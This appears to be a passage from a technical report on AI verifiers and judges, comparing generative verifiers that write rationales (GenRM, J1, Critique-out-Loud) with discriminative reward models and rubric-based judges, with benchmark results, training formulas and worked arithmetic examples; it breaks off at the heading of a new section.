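# Generative verifiers that write rationales before scoring, compared with rubric-based judges

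## What verifiers and judges do

A language model samples its answers, so it can answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. A verifier is a model that estimates whether an answer is correct or good. The simplest verifiers return only a number. A generative verifier gives its judgment as text, usually after writing out its reasoning, and a rubric-based judge checks the answer against a list of explicit criteria and adds up the results. In this report, a candidate is an answer being judged, a rationale is the text a verifier writes about it, and a verdict is the final output, which is a yes or no, a score, or a choice between two answers.

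### Why answers need scores

One use of a verifier is to select the best of several candidate answers. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a model to predict the probability that a solution to a school arithmetic problem is correct. For each test problem they sampled 100 solutions and returned the one with the highest score, a procedure called Best-of-N, where N is the number of samples. This helped about as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size, but the method depends on how accurately the verifier scores. With a 6-billion-parameter verifier, accuracy rose until about 400 samples per problem and then fell. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that a wide enough search turns up wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

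A model's answer can also be chosen without a verifier. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) proposed self-consistency, in which the model answers the same question many times and the most common final answer is selected. With 40 samples per question, the method raised the accuracy of the 540-billion-parameter model PaLM from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, the arithmetic problems that Cobbe's team had released. Voting works only where final answers can match exactly, as numbers and multiple-choice letters do. It also discards a correct answer that the model reaches only once in 40 attempts, which a good verifier could still pick out.

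Verifiers also supply rewards in training. In reinforcement learning, a model (the policy) produces answers, and an algorithm shifts it toward those that earned a high reward. A simple program can compute the reward when there is an answer key or a set of unit tests. Wolfe points out in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that creative writing and much of medicine have no such key. The established remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores the policy's output. A reward model is a verifier in the sense used here. Training against it favours any answer that scores well, including answers it scores highly by mistake.

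Developers also want to evaluate whether one model answers better than another. Because people cannot read every output, developers prompt a general language model, called an LLM judge, to assess the answers without special training. In HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, the judge assesses answers against criteria that physicians wrote for each conversation.

### One wrong answer, scored four ways

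A problem from *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) illustrates how the designs work. A baker uses a quarter of a pound of butter per dozen croissants and plans to bake four dozen a day for a week. How much butter does he need? In the candidate solution, four dozen is 48 croissants, a week's baking is 336, and 336 divided by 12 is 28, so the final answer is 28 pounds. But 28 is the number of dozens, which still has to be multiplied by a quarter of a pound to get the correct answer, 7 pounds.

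A discriminative verifier, or scalar reward model, outputs a number and no text. Developers usually build one by adding a small output layer to a language model to produce the score, as the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes. The one that Zhang and colleagues trained gave this incorrect candidate 0.9999 out of 1, which indicates near certainty that it was correct, and nothing in the output explains the error.

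An LLM judge might be instructed to rate the answer from 1 to 10. It returns a single rating for the whole answer, which depends on whether the model detects the missing step. According to Wolfe, most people who set up such judges also ask for an explanation before the score, because this makes the score more accurate.

The generative verifier in the same experiment checked the candidate line by line. In its rationale, it accepted the first three steps, marked the fourth as incorrect, supplied the missing multiplication and ended with the verdict "No". Counterevidence is a specific finding against a candidate, such as this error, a contradiction or a counterexample. The verifier can still score candidates for ranking, using the probability it assigns to the word "Yes".

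A rubric-based judge needs its criteria before it can start. A rubric for this problem might have four: the answer finds that the week's baking comes to 28 dozen, multiplies by the butter per dozen, arrives at 7 pounds, and shows its working. For the wrong candidate, the judge should tick the first and last and leave the other two blank, and a weighted sum of the ticks gives the score. The rubric's author did much of the checking in advance by solving the problem. With a vaguer list (clear steps, a stated unit, a final answer), the wrong candidate could meet every criterion.

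In their survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) distinguish analytic rubrics, which score several qualities separately, from atomic rubrics, which reduce every criterion to a yes-or-no question, as the croissant list does. They treat a single overall judgment as a forerunner of the rubric rather than a full rubric.

### Two choices behind the designs

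These designs differ in whether the model writes anything before it scores and whether someone has fixed the criteria beforehand. Designs exist for all four combinations of these choices.

| | No list of criteria supplied | Criteria fixed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| **Scores without writing** | Discriminative verifier; LLM judge that returns a bare choice | Multi-objective reward model |
| **Writes, then scores** | Generative verifier with a free rationale; LLM judge that analyses first | Rubric-based judge that explains its decision on each criterion |

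*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines a multi-objective reward model as one that gives each answer several scores, such as separate scores for correctness, readability and verbosity. The model applies set criteria without writing any text.

LLM judges appear in both rows because the prompt determines whether they write a rationale before giving a verdict. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested one judge that only names the answer it prefers and another that writes its own solution, then analyses both candidates before deciding. Generative verifiers can also skip the rationale. The simplest version that Zhang and colleagues built answers "Yes" or "No" straight away.

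A judge can be both generative and rubric-based, and some recent models make the distinction even less clear by writing their own rubrics. The model in *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists the differences between two answers and labels each as material or immaterial (a factual error is material, extra length normally is not). It turns the material differences into criteria, judges both answers on each criterion, and picks a winner, all in one continuous piece of text. STEP-GRM, the model in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), also writes criteria for each pair of answers. It decides whether each criterion favors the first answer, the second or neither, and then makes a final choice. Both papers' results tables list rubric-writing judges under generative reward models.

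In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a judge with rewards that depended only on its verdicts, and its rationales came to include lists of evaluation criteria and reference answers of its own, though nobody had asked for them. In all these cases the criteria are explicit but not fixed in advance, and the model that applies them also chooses them. An experiment that compares a free-writing verifier with a rubric-based judge may therefore change one of the two decisions or both, and if it changes both, nobody can tell which one made the difference.

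### One answer at a time, or two side by side

Pointwise scoring gives one answer an absolute score, for instance from 1 to 10. Pairwise scoring takes two answers to the same question and picks the better one. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) explains that either method can rank a set of answers, by sorting the pointwise scores or by holding a vote or tournament over the pairwise choices. A tournament that compares every pair needs many comparisons, 45 for ten candidates.

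Pointwise scores take little compute to produce and can be used directly as training rewards. But according to *Rubric-ARROW* (2026), they are often too coarse to separate answers of similar quality on subjective tasks. For example, a judge may give both answers an 8. Many pairwise judges show position bias, meaning that their verdict changes when the two answers swap places in the prompt. A pointwise judge cannot have this problem because it never sees the other answer.

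### How developers train them

Discriminative verifiers learn from labels. Some learn from solutions marked correct or incorrect. Others learn from pairs in which people preferred one answer, and there the usual basis is the Bradley–Terry model, which Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, set out. If the model gives answers *a* and *b* the scores *r*(*a*) and *r*(*b*), the predicted probability that people prefer *a* is

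$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred, and a response that leads by 2 points has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded preferences as well as possible.

Models that write need other methods, and three of them come up again and again.

**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains a model to predict the desired output for each example input, token by token. For a generative verifier, the input is a problem with a candidate solution, and the output is a rationale that ends in the correct verdict. Because the model learns to imitate the example rationales, it can also learn their flaws.

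**Direct preference optimization (DPO)** trains a model on pairs of outputs, one preferred and one rejected. It raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one, measured against a reference copy of the model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method and showed that it needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning.

**Group relative policy optimization (GRPO)** is a reinforcement learning method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model produces a group of outputs for the same prompt, each output gets a reward, and the group's average reward serves as the baseline. Training makes outputs with rewards above the baseline more likely and those with rewards below it less likely.

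In GRPO the size of the push for output *i*, its advantage, is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

where *r*ᵢ is the reward for that output, *m* is the average reward in the group and *s* is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a judge writes eight rationales about one pair of answers, and three of them end in the right verdict and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation about 0.48, so each correct output gets an advantage of about 1.3 and each wrong one about −0.8. If all eight verdicts are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that pair. The RightDiff team therefore trained on pairs that their model had judged correctly in two to six of eight attempts.

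In outcome-only training, as in this example, the reward depends only on the verdict. A careless rationale that reaches the right verdict gets the same reward as a careful one. The reward therefore doesn't ensure that the rationale is sound (its claims are true and support the verdict) or faithful (its stated reasons caused the verdict).

### What the benchmarks test

Three collections of answer pairs appear repeatedly in this research. One answer in each pair is known to be better, and verifiers are measured by how often they pick it.

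RewardBench, by Lambert and colleagues, is the broadest of these benchmarks. Its roughly 3,000 pairs of answers cover ordinary chat, harder chat questions with wrong answers that look good, safety (refusing dangerous requests but not harmless ones that sound alarming), and reasoning (mathematics and code). Random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

Liu and colleagues built RM-Bench because many older test pairs matched a strong model's answer with a weak model's, so a verifier could succeed by recognising the strong model's style. In RM-Bench, the two answers usually come from the same model and may differ very little. In one pair explaining Schrödinger's cat, the wrong answer has "entanglement" in place of "superposition". A reward model scored the two answers 4.47 and 4.48, and gave 4.66 to a longer version with the same error. The benchmark includes each answer in three styles (short, detailed,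 and detailed with formatting) and compares every style of the right answer with every style of the wrong one. In the hard cases, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, a leading reward model of 2024 scored 46.6%, which is worse than guessing.

JudgeBench tests whether a judge can recognise correct answers to difficult questions. Tan and colleagues sampled several answers per question from GPT-4o, kept the questions it answered correctly only some of the time, and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. The main set has 350 pairs in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Since one model wrote both answers, a judge can learn little from their style about which is correct, though the questions may be unusually hard for GPT-4o when it acts as the judge. A second set has 270 pairs from Claude models, and *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language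 Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2026) also uses this set.

Papers usually report JudgeBench results as positional consistent accuracy. The judge sees each pair twice, with the order swapped. Under the strict rule in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025), a pair counts as correct only if the judge picks the better answer both times. The original JudgeBench rule is slightly milder and also accepts one correct choice plus one tie. A judge that is right in both orders on 60 of 100 pairs, in one order on 30, and in neither on 10 has an ordinary accuracy of 75% but a positional consistent accuracy of 60% under the strict rule. A judge that always picks the first answer scores 50% by the ordinary measure and zero by the strict one, while independent coin flips average 25% by the strict measure.

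Percentages from different benchmarks are not directly comparable. Whitehouse and colleagues report 69.5% on RewardBench and 32.3% on JudgeBench for the same small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but the RewardBench figure comes from showing each pair of responses in one random order, and the JudgeBench figure from showing each pair in both orders. Rankings can also change between benchmarks. In the STEP-GRM paper's table, the discriminative verifier Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scores higher than the generative JudgeLRM-Qwen3-8B on RewardBench (93.8% to 82.2%) but lower on RM-Bench (67.3% to 74.4%).

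## How a written rationale becomes a score

GenRM, which Zhang and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, published in August 2024, is the generative verifier that caught the missing multiplication in the croissant problem. It treats verification as ordinary text prediction. At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. If the text is a problem, a candidate solution and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", the probability of "Yes" can serve as the candidate's score. Nearly all of the paper's gains come from the version that writes a rationale before answering.

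### The discriminative verifier it had to beat

The team trained GenRM and its main rival from the same base models, Google's small open-weight Gemma family. The rival was a discriminative verifier. It reads a problem *x* and a candidate *y* in a single pass and produces a raw number *z*, the model's output for one special token in its vocabulary. The sigmoid function squeezes *z* into a score between 0 and 1:

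$$r(x, y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Training lowers the binary cross-entropy loss. For one correct candidate *y*⁺ and one incorrect candidate *y*⁻, this loss is

$$L = -\log r(x, y^{+}) - \log\bigl(1 - r(x, y^{-})\bigr)$$

An incorrect candidate with a score of 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the loss, and one with a score of 0.999 adds about 6.9, so confident mistakes are penalized most. Any reasoning about the candidate has to happen in a single pass. Running the verifier again doesn't help, because it returns the same score.

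### The probability of "Yes"

The direct version of GenRM writes no rationale. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to follow the yes-or-no question, which the formulas below shorten to *I*, with "Yes" for correct candidates and "No" for incorrect ones. Its score is

$$r_{\text{direct}}(x, y) = p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, I)$$

The probability of "Yes" is more useful than the word itself for Best-of-N selection because it breaks ties. If six of sixteen candidates get a "Yes", probabilities such as 0.97 and 0.58 still put them in order.

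The direct version is mathematically very close to the discriminative verifier. When the model puts nearly all of its probability on the two verdict tokens, the probability of "No" is approximately one minus the probability of "Yes", and the fine-tuning loss becomes approximately the same binary cross-entropy. Both models also have to do all their checking in one pass. Zhang and colleagues describe the direct version's performance in their experiments as comparable to the discriminative verifier's or slightly better. Reading the score from a word therefore did little by itself to improve performance, but it left the model able to write a rationale, which the other version of GenRM depends on.

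### Writing first, then averaging

To get a rationale, the prompt changes to "Let's verify step by step." The model writes a rationale *v*, the yes-or-no question follows, and the score is again the probability of "Yes":

$$r_{\text{CoT}}(x, y) = p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, I_{\text{CoT}}, v, I), \qquad v \sim p(\cdot \mid x, y, I_{\text{CoT}})$$

Here *I* with the subscript CoT ("chain of thought") is the step-by-step instruction, and the tilde means that the model samples *v* from its own distribution. The rationale is now part of the input to the verdict. If it contains a corrected calculation that differs from the candidate's, the model can use that difference when it assigns a probability to "Yes".

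Because the rationale is a random sample, a second attempt can find an error that the first one missed, or invent one. GenRM therefore samples *K* rationales for each candidate and averages the resulting probabilities:

$$r_{K}(x, y) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, I_{\text{CoT}}, v_i, I)$$

The paper calls this majority voting, although the formula averages probabilities rather than counting verdicts. The two methods give nearly the same score when each rationale ends in a confident "Yes" or "No". The main results use *K* = 32.

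### Two wrong answers, two kinds of score

In one GSM8K problem, Tim cancels a $60 cable package and subscribes to streaming services. Netflix costs $10 a month. Hulu and Disney Plus normally cost $10 each, with 20% off for taking both. The candidate solution calculates the bundle price as 80% of $10, or $8, and gives Tim's savings as $42. This is wrong because the $10 price applies to each service. The bundle costs 80% of $20, or $16, so Tim pays $26 and saves $34.

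The discriminative verifier scored this candidate 0.999. GenRM's rationale marked the bundle price as incorrect and worked out the $16, and the average score over 32 sampled rationales was 0.0015. Every rationale must have led to a low score, since a single confident "Yes" would have raised the average to at least 0.03.

The second example comes from MATH, a set of high-school competition problems much harder than anything in the verifiers' training data. A line is given by *x* = 8 + 2*t*, *y* = −1 + 3*t*, and the task is to write it as *y* = *mx* + *b*. The candidate solution correctly substitutes *t* = (*x* − 8)/2 but simplifies incorrectly, giving *b* = −23/2 instead of −1 − 12 = −13. The discriminative verifier scored it 0.827. One of GenRM's rationales redid the algebra, reached −13 and ended in "No", but the average score across its rationales was 0.438.

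If each rationale ended in a near-certain verdict, an average of 0.438 corresponds to about 14 votes for "Yes" and 18 for "No". A verifier that wrote only one rationale would have accepted this wrong answer about 44% of the time. Even the average is unreliable for an accept-or-reject decision. With 32 independent votes this evenly split, its standard deviation is about 0.09, so another run could easily average above 0.5.

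Best-of-N only needs the wrong answer to score below a right one, and averaging over many rationales makes that much more likely. Suppose 80% of the rationales for a correct candidate lead to a "Yes", against 44% for the wrong answer to the same problem. With one rationale each, the correct candidate scores higher 45% of the time, scores lower 9% of the time, and ties 46% of the time. With 32 rationales each, it has the higher average more than 99% of the time.

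This works only when a verifier's mistakes vary from one rationale to the next. If most rationales miss the same error, a larger *K* makes the score more consistent but still wrong.

The discriminative verifier also scored a correct answer too low. In another appendix example, Joey loses 8 pounds in 4 weeks, and Sandy needs 4 weeks to lose what Joey loses in one. The candidate solution gives the correct answer, that Sandy needs 16 weeks to lose the same 8 pounds. The discriminative verifier gave it 0.04, while GenRM wrote a rationale that marked both steps correct and ended in "Yes". The paper's examples are hand-picked, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't show how often it works.

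### Where the training rationales came from

A model learning to write rationales needs examples to imitate, and human-written ones are expensive. For GSM8K, Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 1.0 Pro, a larger Google model of the time, write the rationales. The same model had generated the candidate solutions, 50 for each of about 7,200 training problems, and the team kept at most 16 correct and 16 incorrect solutions per problem.

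An obvious recipe is to ask the model to verify each solution and keep only the rationales that reach the right verdict. This also keeps lucky guesses, because a model that guesses between two verdicts is right half the time. Suppose it properly checks the solution in 30 of 100 attempts and guesses in the other 70. About 65 rationales pass the filter, and about 35 of those are lucky guesses.

To fix this, the team let Gemini see a reference solution, meaning any solution that reached the correct final answer, while it wrote. The prompt told the model to act as a maths teacher and use this "Expected Answer" to find any erroneous step. The team then kept only rationales with the right verdict for the training set. The labels could also be wrong, since an automatic answer checker can reject a correct answer in an unusual format, and a solution can reach the right number by faulty reasoning.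 To guard against this, the team used a candidate solution's rationales only if more than half of them agreed with the checker.

The verifier was not given the reference solution in fine-tuning or at test time, but it did learn the format. Many of its rationales contain lines headed "Expected Answer", followed by a calculation that the verifier generates itself. In effect, it solves the problem alongside the candidate and looks for where the two solutions differ.

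Zhang and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter Gemma verifier to pick the best of 16 candidate solutions to each GSM8K problem (Best-of-16). They solved 91.7% of the problems when the writer of the training rationales had a reference solution, and 87.8% when the writer had none. Training on several rationales per solution also helped, perhaps because their errors partly cancel out.

The filters check only verdicts, so flawed reasoning can still get through, and the trained verifier also sometimes produces it. In one appendix example, the rationale calculates that a customer can get six scoops of ice cream, then gives the expected answer as four. It still correctly rejects a candidate answer of three.

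For two simpler tasks, joining the last letters of a list of words and sorting words alphabetically, a program wrote flawless rationales. These tasks show what the method can do when the training text contains no errors.

### Training on solutions as well

GenRM's training data also includes correct solutions, so the model learns to solve problems as well as to check them. The combined loss is

$$L_{\text{GenRM}} = L_{\text{SFT}}(\text{verification data}) + \lambda \, L_{\text{SFT}}(\text{correct solutions})$$

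where *L* with the subscript SFT is the usual fine-tuning loss, the sum of −log *p* over the tokens of the target text. The weight λ was 1/4 for GSM8K and 1/3 for the word tasks.

Adding solutions to the training data improved verification on every task for both versions of GenRM, although too large a share of them made it worse. This makes sense because the verifier checks a candidate by solving the problem itself, so practice at solving should help. A model trained on both verification rationales and solutions also wrote better solutions than one trained on solutions alone, and the gain was larger on the word tasks, where the rationales had no errors.

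The formula also shows that training mostly teaches the model to imitate the wording of long rationales, because the verdict is only a single token at the end of each one.

### What the experiments found

For mathematics, Zhang and colleagues trained Gemma verifiers of 2, 7 and 9 billion parameters only on GSM8K. All of them ranked the same candidates, written by Gemini 1.0 Pro. With the 9-billion-parameter verifier and *K* = 32, Best-of-16 selection raised the share of GSM8K problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. On 500 MATH problems, Best-of-32 raised it from 28% to 44.6%, although the verifier had trained only on grade-school problems. On the two word tasks, a 2-billion-parameter verifier raised the average from 5% to 45.3%, close to what a perfect verifier would achieve with the same candidates.

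The starting figures in these comparisons are for a single answer with no verifier, so the gains include the effect of adding a verifier and overstate what the rationale contributes. The paper's results on four mathematics subjects from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, separate the two effects.

| MMLU subject | One answer, no verifier | Discriminative verifier | GenRM with rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
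| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

Most of the improvement comes from having any trained verifier. In abstract algebra, the discriminative verifier accounts for 12.1 of the 15.6 points. GenRM adds another 0.5 to 3.5 points, with larger gains in the harder subjects. Its advantage was larger on MATH, where it needed only about 5 candidates per problem to match the discriminative verifier with 32.

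Since the direct version had roughly tied with the discriminative verifier, most of this extra gain must come from the rationale and the votes. Even without voting, GenRM with a single rationale could beat the discriminative verifier on college mathematics. On GSM8K, averaging two sampled rationales beat using one rationale generated by always choosing the most probable token, and accuracy kept rising as more rationales were averaged.

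The team searched a wider range of training settings for the discriminative verifier than for GenRM, but the comparison gives GenRM far more computation. To rank 16 candidates with 32 rationales each, GenRM generates 512 rationales, while the discriminative verifier computes 16 scores.

Compute alone doesn't explain the result either. The team prompted Gemini 1.0 Pro as an LLM judge, with 32 rationales per candidate, and it did worse on GSM8K than even the smallest GenRM. Gemini had written the rationales GenRM learned from, but it had a reference solution to consult, and filters then removed the rationales with wrong verdicts. The small verifiers therefore trained on better rationales than Gemini could produce unaided.

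### A critique that feeds a numeric score

In the same month, *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul and colleagues, 2024) combined a written critique with a conventional scalar score. It uses one language model with two output layers. The text layer generates a critique of the answer, and the reward layer then takes the question, answer and critique and outputs a number. The model learns to produce this score by training with the Bradley–Terry loss on pairs of answers, as an ordinary reward model does, and doesn't use a "Yes" token.

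Training took three steps. First, a much larger model, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, wrote critiques of both answers in each pair, and the smaller model learned to imitate them. The smaller model then wrote its own critiques of the same answers to replace the originals. Finally, the reward layer learned to score answers from these new critiques, with a second loss term to preserve the model's ability to write critiques.

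Without the replacement step, the reward layer learned from the large model's critiques, and average accuracy on RewardBench fell by 5.60 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 3.03 points for the 70-billion-parameter one. At test time the reward layer receives only the model's own critiques, and it is less accurate if it was trained on better ones.

With that step, the 8-billion-parameter model beat a conventional reward model of the same size by 4.65 points on RewardBench, and the 70-billion-parameter model did so by 5.84. The gains were smaller when the models chose the best of 16 answers on ArenaHard, a set of 500 open-ended user requests, where the win rate rose by 1.84 points for the smaller model and 0.89 for the larger. The same 405-billion-parameter model labelled the training pairs and judged the ArenaHard results, so that test partly measures how well the reward models learned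 to predict that model's preferences.

Averaging helped much less than it did for GenRM. Ankner and colleagues averaged the scores from up to 16 critiques, which improved accuracy only in RewardBench's reasoning category, by at most 0.70 points. Within that category, only answers with one or two reasoning steps benefited consistently. For longer answers, accuracy fell when they averaged more than eight critiques. They don't establish why, but several critiques of a chat answer may repeat the same opinion, leaving little random error for averaging to remove.

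Zhang and colleagues objected that nobody had filtered these critiques for correctness, and they expected poor checking on reasoning problems as a result. Later work still used the two-part idea. In *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that their version was 3.7% to 7.3% more accurate than standard reward models and LLM judges.

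### From correct answers to preferences

Training GenRM requires solutions labeled as correct or incorrect. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar method to preference data, where the only label is which of two answers people or a stronger model preferred. Its model, also called GenRM, reads both answers and outputs a token for the better one, either directly or after writing a rationale. All versions started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

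Without reference solutions, the team had to train the model on its own rationales, and they tried two methods. STaR-SFT trains the model to imitate only the rationales that led to the preferred answer. STaR-DPO applies direct preference optimization to pairs of rationales, one that led to the correct choice and one that led to the wrong choice.

Training the model to imitate rationales did not improve its accuracy. After training on UltraFeedback, a set of 61,000 general preference pairs, the STaR-SFT model scored 67.4% on held-out pairs, compared with 67.75% for the untrained model with a step-by-step prompt. STaR-DPO reached 73.9%. STaR-SFT filters rationales only by which of the two answers they choose, so many lucky guesses get through. STaR-DPO may have done better because it also learns from rationales that led to the wrong choice.

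On familiar data, writing a rationale first gave no advantage over scoring directly. The direct version, a Bradley–Terry reward model and STaR-DPO all scored between 73% and 74% on the UltraFeedback pairs. On UltraInteract, a set of mathematics, coding and logic problems, STaR-DPO scored 90.2%, while the models that write no rationale scored roughly 94%.

The order changed on unfamiliar data. After training on UltraInteract, STaR-DPO scored 87.2% on RewardBench's reasoning category, while the direct version scored 70.8% and the Bradley–Terry model did worse than chance. The untrained LLM judge scored 76.6%, so both models trained without rationales did worse than a model with no training. After training on UltraFeedback, the gap was narrower, with STaR-DPO scoring 81.9% on the whole of RewardBench and the direct version 78.9%. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that rationales helped more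 as the test problems became less like the training problems.

The scores for the models that write rationales come from majority votes over 32 samples. Mahan and colleagues found that voting added 1.6 points on UltraFeedback, 4.6 on UltraInteract, and between 3.8 and 4.9 on RewardBench.

### Should the writer know the answer?

Mahan and colleagues also trained a model on rationales written with the winning answer already known. It matched STaR-DPO on familiar data but did worse than the untrained judge on RewardBench. They hypothesize that the rationales were unlike anything the model would write unprompted, so it learned to reproduce them on familiar problems but made mistakes on new ones.

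Another of their experiments supports this. A first round of training on GPT-4's rationales gave 62.9% on UltraFeedback, and two further rounds on the model's own rationales raised that to 71.7%. Ankner and colleagues' finding about self-written critiques is also consistent with this.

GenRM fits this hypothesis less well. A different model wrote its training rationales after seeing a correct solution, yet the resulting verifiers still generalized from grade-school to competition mathematics. One likely reason is that a reference solution contains the correct working, which the writer can use to find an actual error, whereas a writer told only which answer won has a conclusion to defend and no means of checking it. The subject matter also differs, since a line of arithmetic is right or wrong and a preference between chat answers often isn't. Neither paper includes an experiment that would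 separate these explanations.

### What later systems kept

Newer models have long since replaced Gemma 2, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Llama 3, so the absolute scores above are of little use for judging current models. Several parts of the method are still in use.

Token probability is the most common of the scoring methods still in use, often without any training of the verifier. In *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025), the reward is the probability that a model answers "Yes" to a question about a criterion. *Score × Decoder* (2026) has a model assess its own answer, using a prompt that stops just before the verdict. The score is the probability of a tick divided by the probability of a cross, so probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 give a score of 4.

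*Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers* (2026) compared using a verifier's yes-or-no verdict with using its probability to pick the best of several generated images. On GenEval, which tests whether an image has the objects, colours and positions specified in the prompt, accuracy was 74.7% with the verdict alone and 80.5% with the probability. Two other verifiers gained 3.5 and 2.5 points from using the probability.

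*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) extends the idea from two tokens to a whole rating scale. A judge that rates an answer 7 might have given 50% probability to "7", 30% to "8" and 20% to "9". The expected score is then 7.7, which distinguishes this answer from another rated 7 whose probability was split between "6" and "7". The framework also repeats the evaluation, as GenRM does with its *K* rationales, and splits the judgment into separate criteria. It reached state-of-the-art results on several benchmarks for AI agents, including SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs.

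The judges in *EnGRICH* (2026) still write a critique before choosing A or B, much as Mahan and colleagues' model did. *RRC* (2026) found that during training, a policy improved further when its generative reward model used more compute on each judgment. *MM-RLHF* (2025), a project on models that handle images as well as text, keeps the two-layer design. One layer learns to write critiques from human annotations, and another turns each critique into a number.

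The source of the rationales has changed the most. *GRAM-R²* (2025) identifies the cost of human-written rationales as a main obstacle to reward models that reason. *EnGRICH* uses human critiques in training. Reinforcement learning can avoid this cost because it can reward a correct verdict without a rationale to imitate. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) uses reinforcement learning first to train a language model as a judge, then to train a policy on that judge's scores.

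## Training verifiers to reason, and what the reasoning adds

GenRM learned by imitating rationales that had passed a filter. By 2025 several teams had turned to reinforcement learning, which needs labels but no example rationales. The verifier writes several rationales for the same candidates, a program rewards those whose verdict matches the label, and GRPO or a similar algorithm updates the verifier before it writes the next batch. *JudgeLRM* (2025) describes an early example, a small judge that outperformed DeepSeek-R1, a far larger reasoning model.

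### Rewarding the right verdict

This kind of training requires knowing which verdict is right, and most chat requests have no answer key. Whitehouse and colleagues, who built J1 at Meta, got around this by building pairs in which one answer ought to be worse. For each of 17,000 real user requests, a language model altered the request and answered the altered version, and that answer became the losing candidate for the original. Another 5,000 pairs came from MATH problems, where the loser is a solution that doesn't reach the known final answer. The method needs no human labels, but an answer to an altered request will sometimes be as good as the answer it is paired with.

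The basic reward is 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one. To counter position bias, each training batch contains every pair in both orders, and the judge earns a second reward only if it is right both times. Penalties for wrong verdicts and rewards for correct formatting didn't help. The 8-billion-parameter judge averaged 61.8% over five benchmarks with the plain reward, 60.4% with the penalty and 61.0% with the formatting reward.

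The next table compares J1 with other ways of training the same models. EvalPlanner, an earlier judge, was trained on the same kind of synthetic pairs with two rounds of DPO. The distilled models were trained to imitate 800,000 examples of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The figures are averages over five benchmarks, including RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench.

| Starting model | Untrained judge | Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | EvalPlanner (DPO) | J1 |
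|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 48.3% | 54.7% | 56.2% | 61.9% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 64.3% | 67.4% | 73.2% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 77.3% | – | – | 80.8% |

The comparison with EvalPlanner comes closest to isolating the effect of reinforcement learning, and J1's advantage there shrinks from 5.7 points for the small model to 1.8 for the large one. Qwen3 already reasons before it answers, and J1's training added only 3.5 points to its average and 0.6 points on JudgeBench. Much of the gain for the Llama models may therefore come from learning to reason at all. Qwen3 gained more on PPE Correctness, a benchmark of 12,700 answer pairs from tests of mathematics, science, coding and instruction-following, where its accuracy rose from 66.5% to 76.8%.

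J1's rationales are short, about 500 tokens for a pair of candidate answers. In one example, the problem is to add up the sums of all two-element subsets of the whole numbers from 1 to 6. The judge first solves the problem itself. Each number appears in five subsets and the six numbers add up to 21, so the total is 105. The judge then accepts the candidate that reached 105 and finds the addition error in the other.

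Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a pointwise judge without pointwise labels. It scores the two answers from 0 to 10 in separate prompts and is rewarded if the better answer gets the higher score. On PPE Correctness, the 32-billion-parameter pairwise judge picked the better answer in both orders for 65.2% of pairs. The pointwise judge ranked 69.3% of pairs correctly but gave equal scores in another 13.0%. A model trained on both tasks outperformed the specialists at each, reaching 70.6% when it scored answers separately. *J4R* (2026) addresses position bias by modifying GRPO, and its 7-billion-parameter judge matches or beats larger GRPO-trained judges on JudgeBench.

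Similar projects differ mostly in how much data they use and what comes before reinforcement learning. RM-R1 first fine-tunes on 9,000 examples and then applies reinforcement learning to 64,000. JudgeLRM skips the fine-tuning and uses 100,000 examples. The Reward Reasoning Model also uses far more data than J1.

Training a verifier to reason doesn't guarantee that it will beat one that scores without writing a rationale. *Beyond Length Scaling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports averages over five benchmarks of 68.8% for JudgeLRM and 70.1% for the better of two RM-R1 versions, both with 7 billion parameters. Skywork-Reward, a discriminative model with 8 billion parameters, averages 76.5%. These models differ in base model and training data, so the gap can't be attributed to reasoning alone.

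### DeepSeek-GRM writes its own principles

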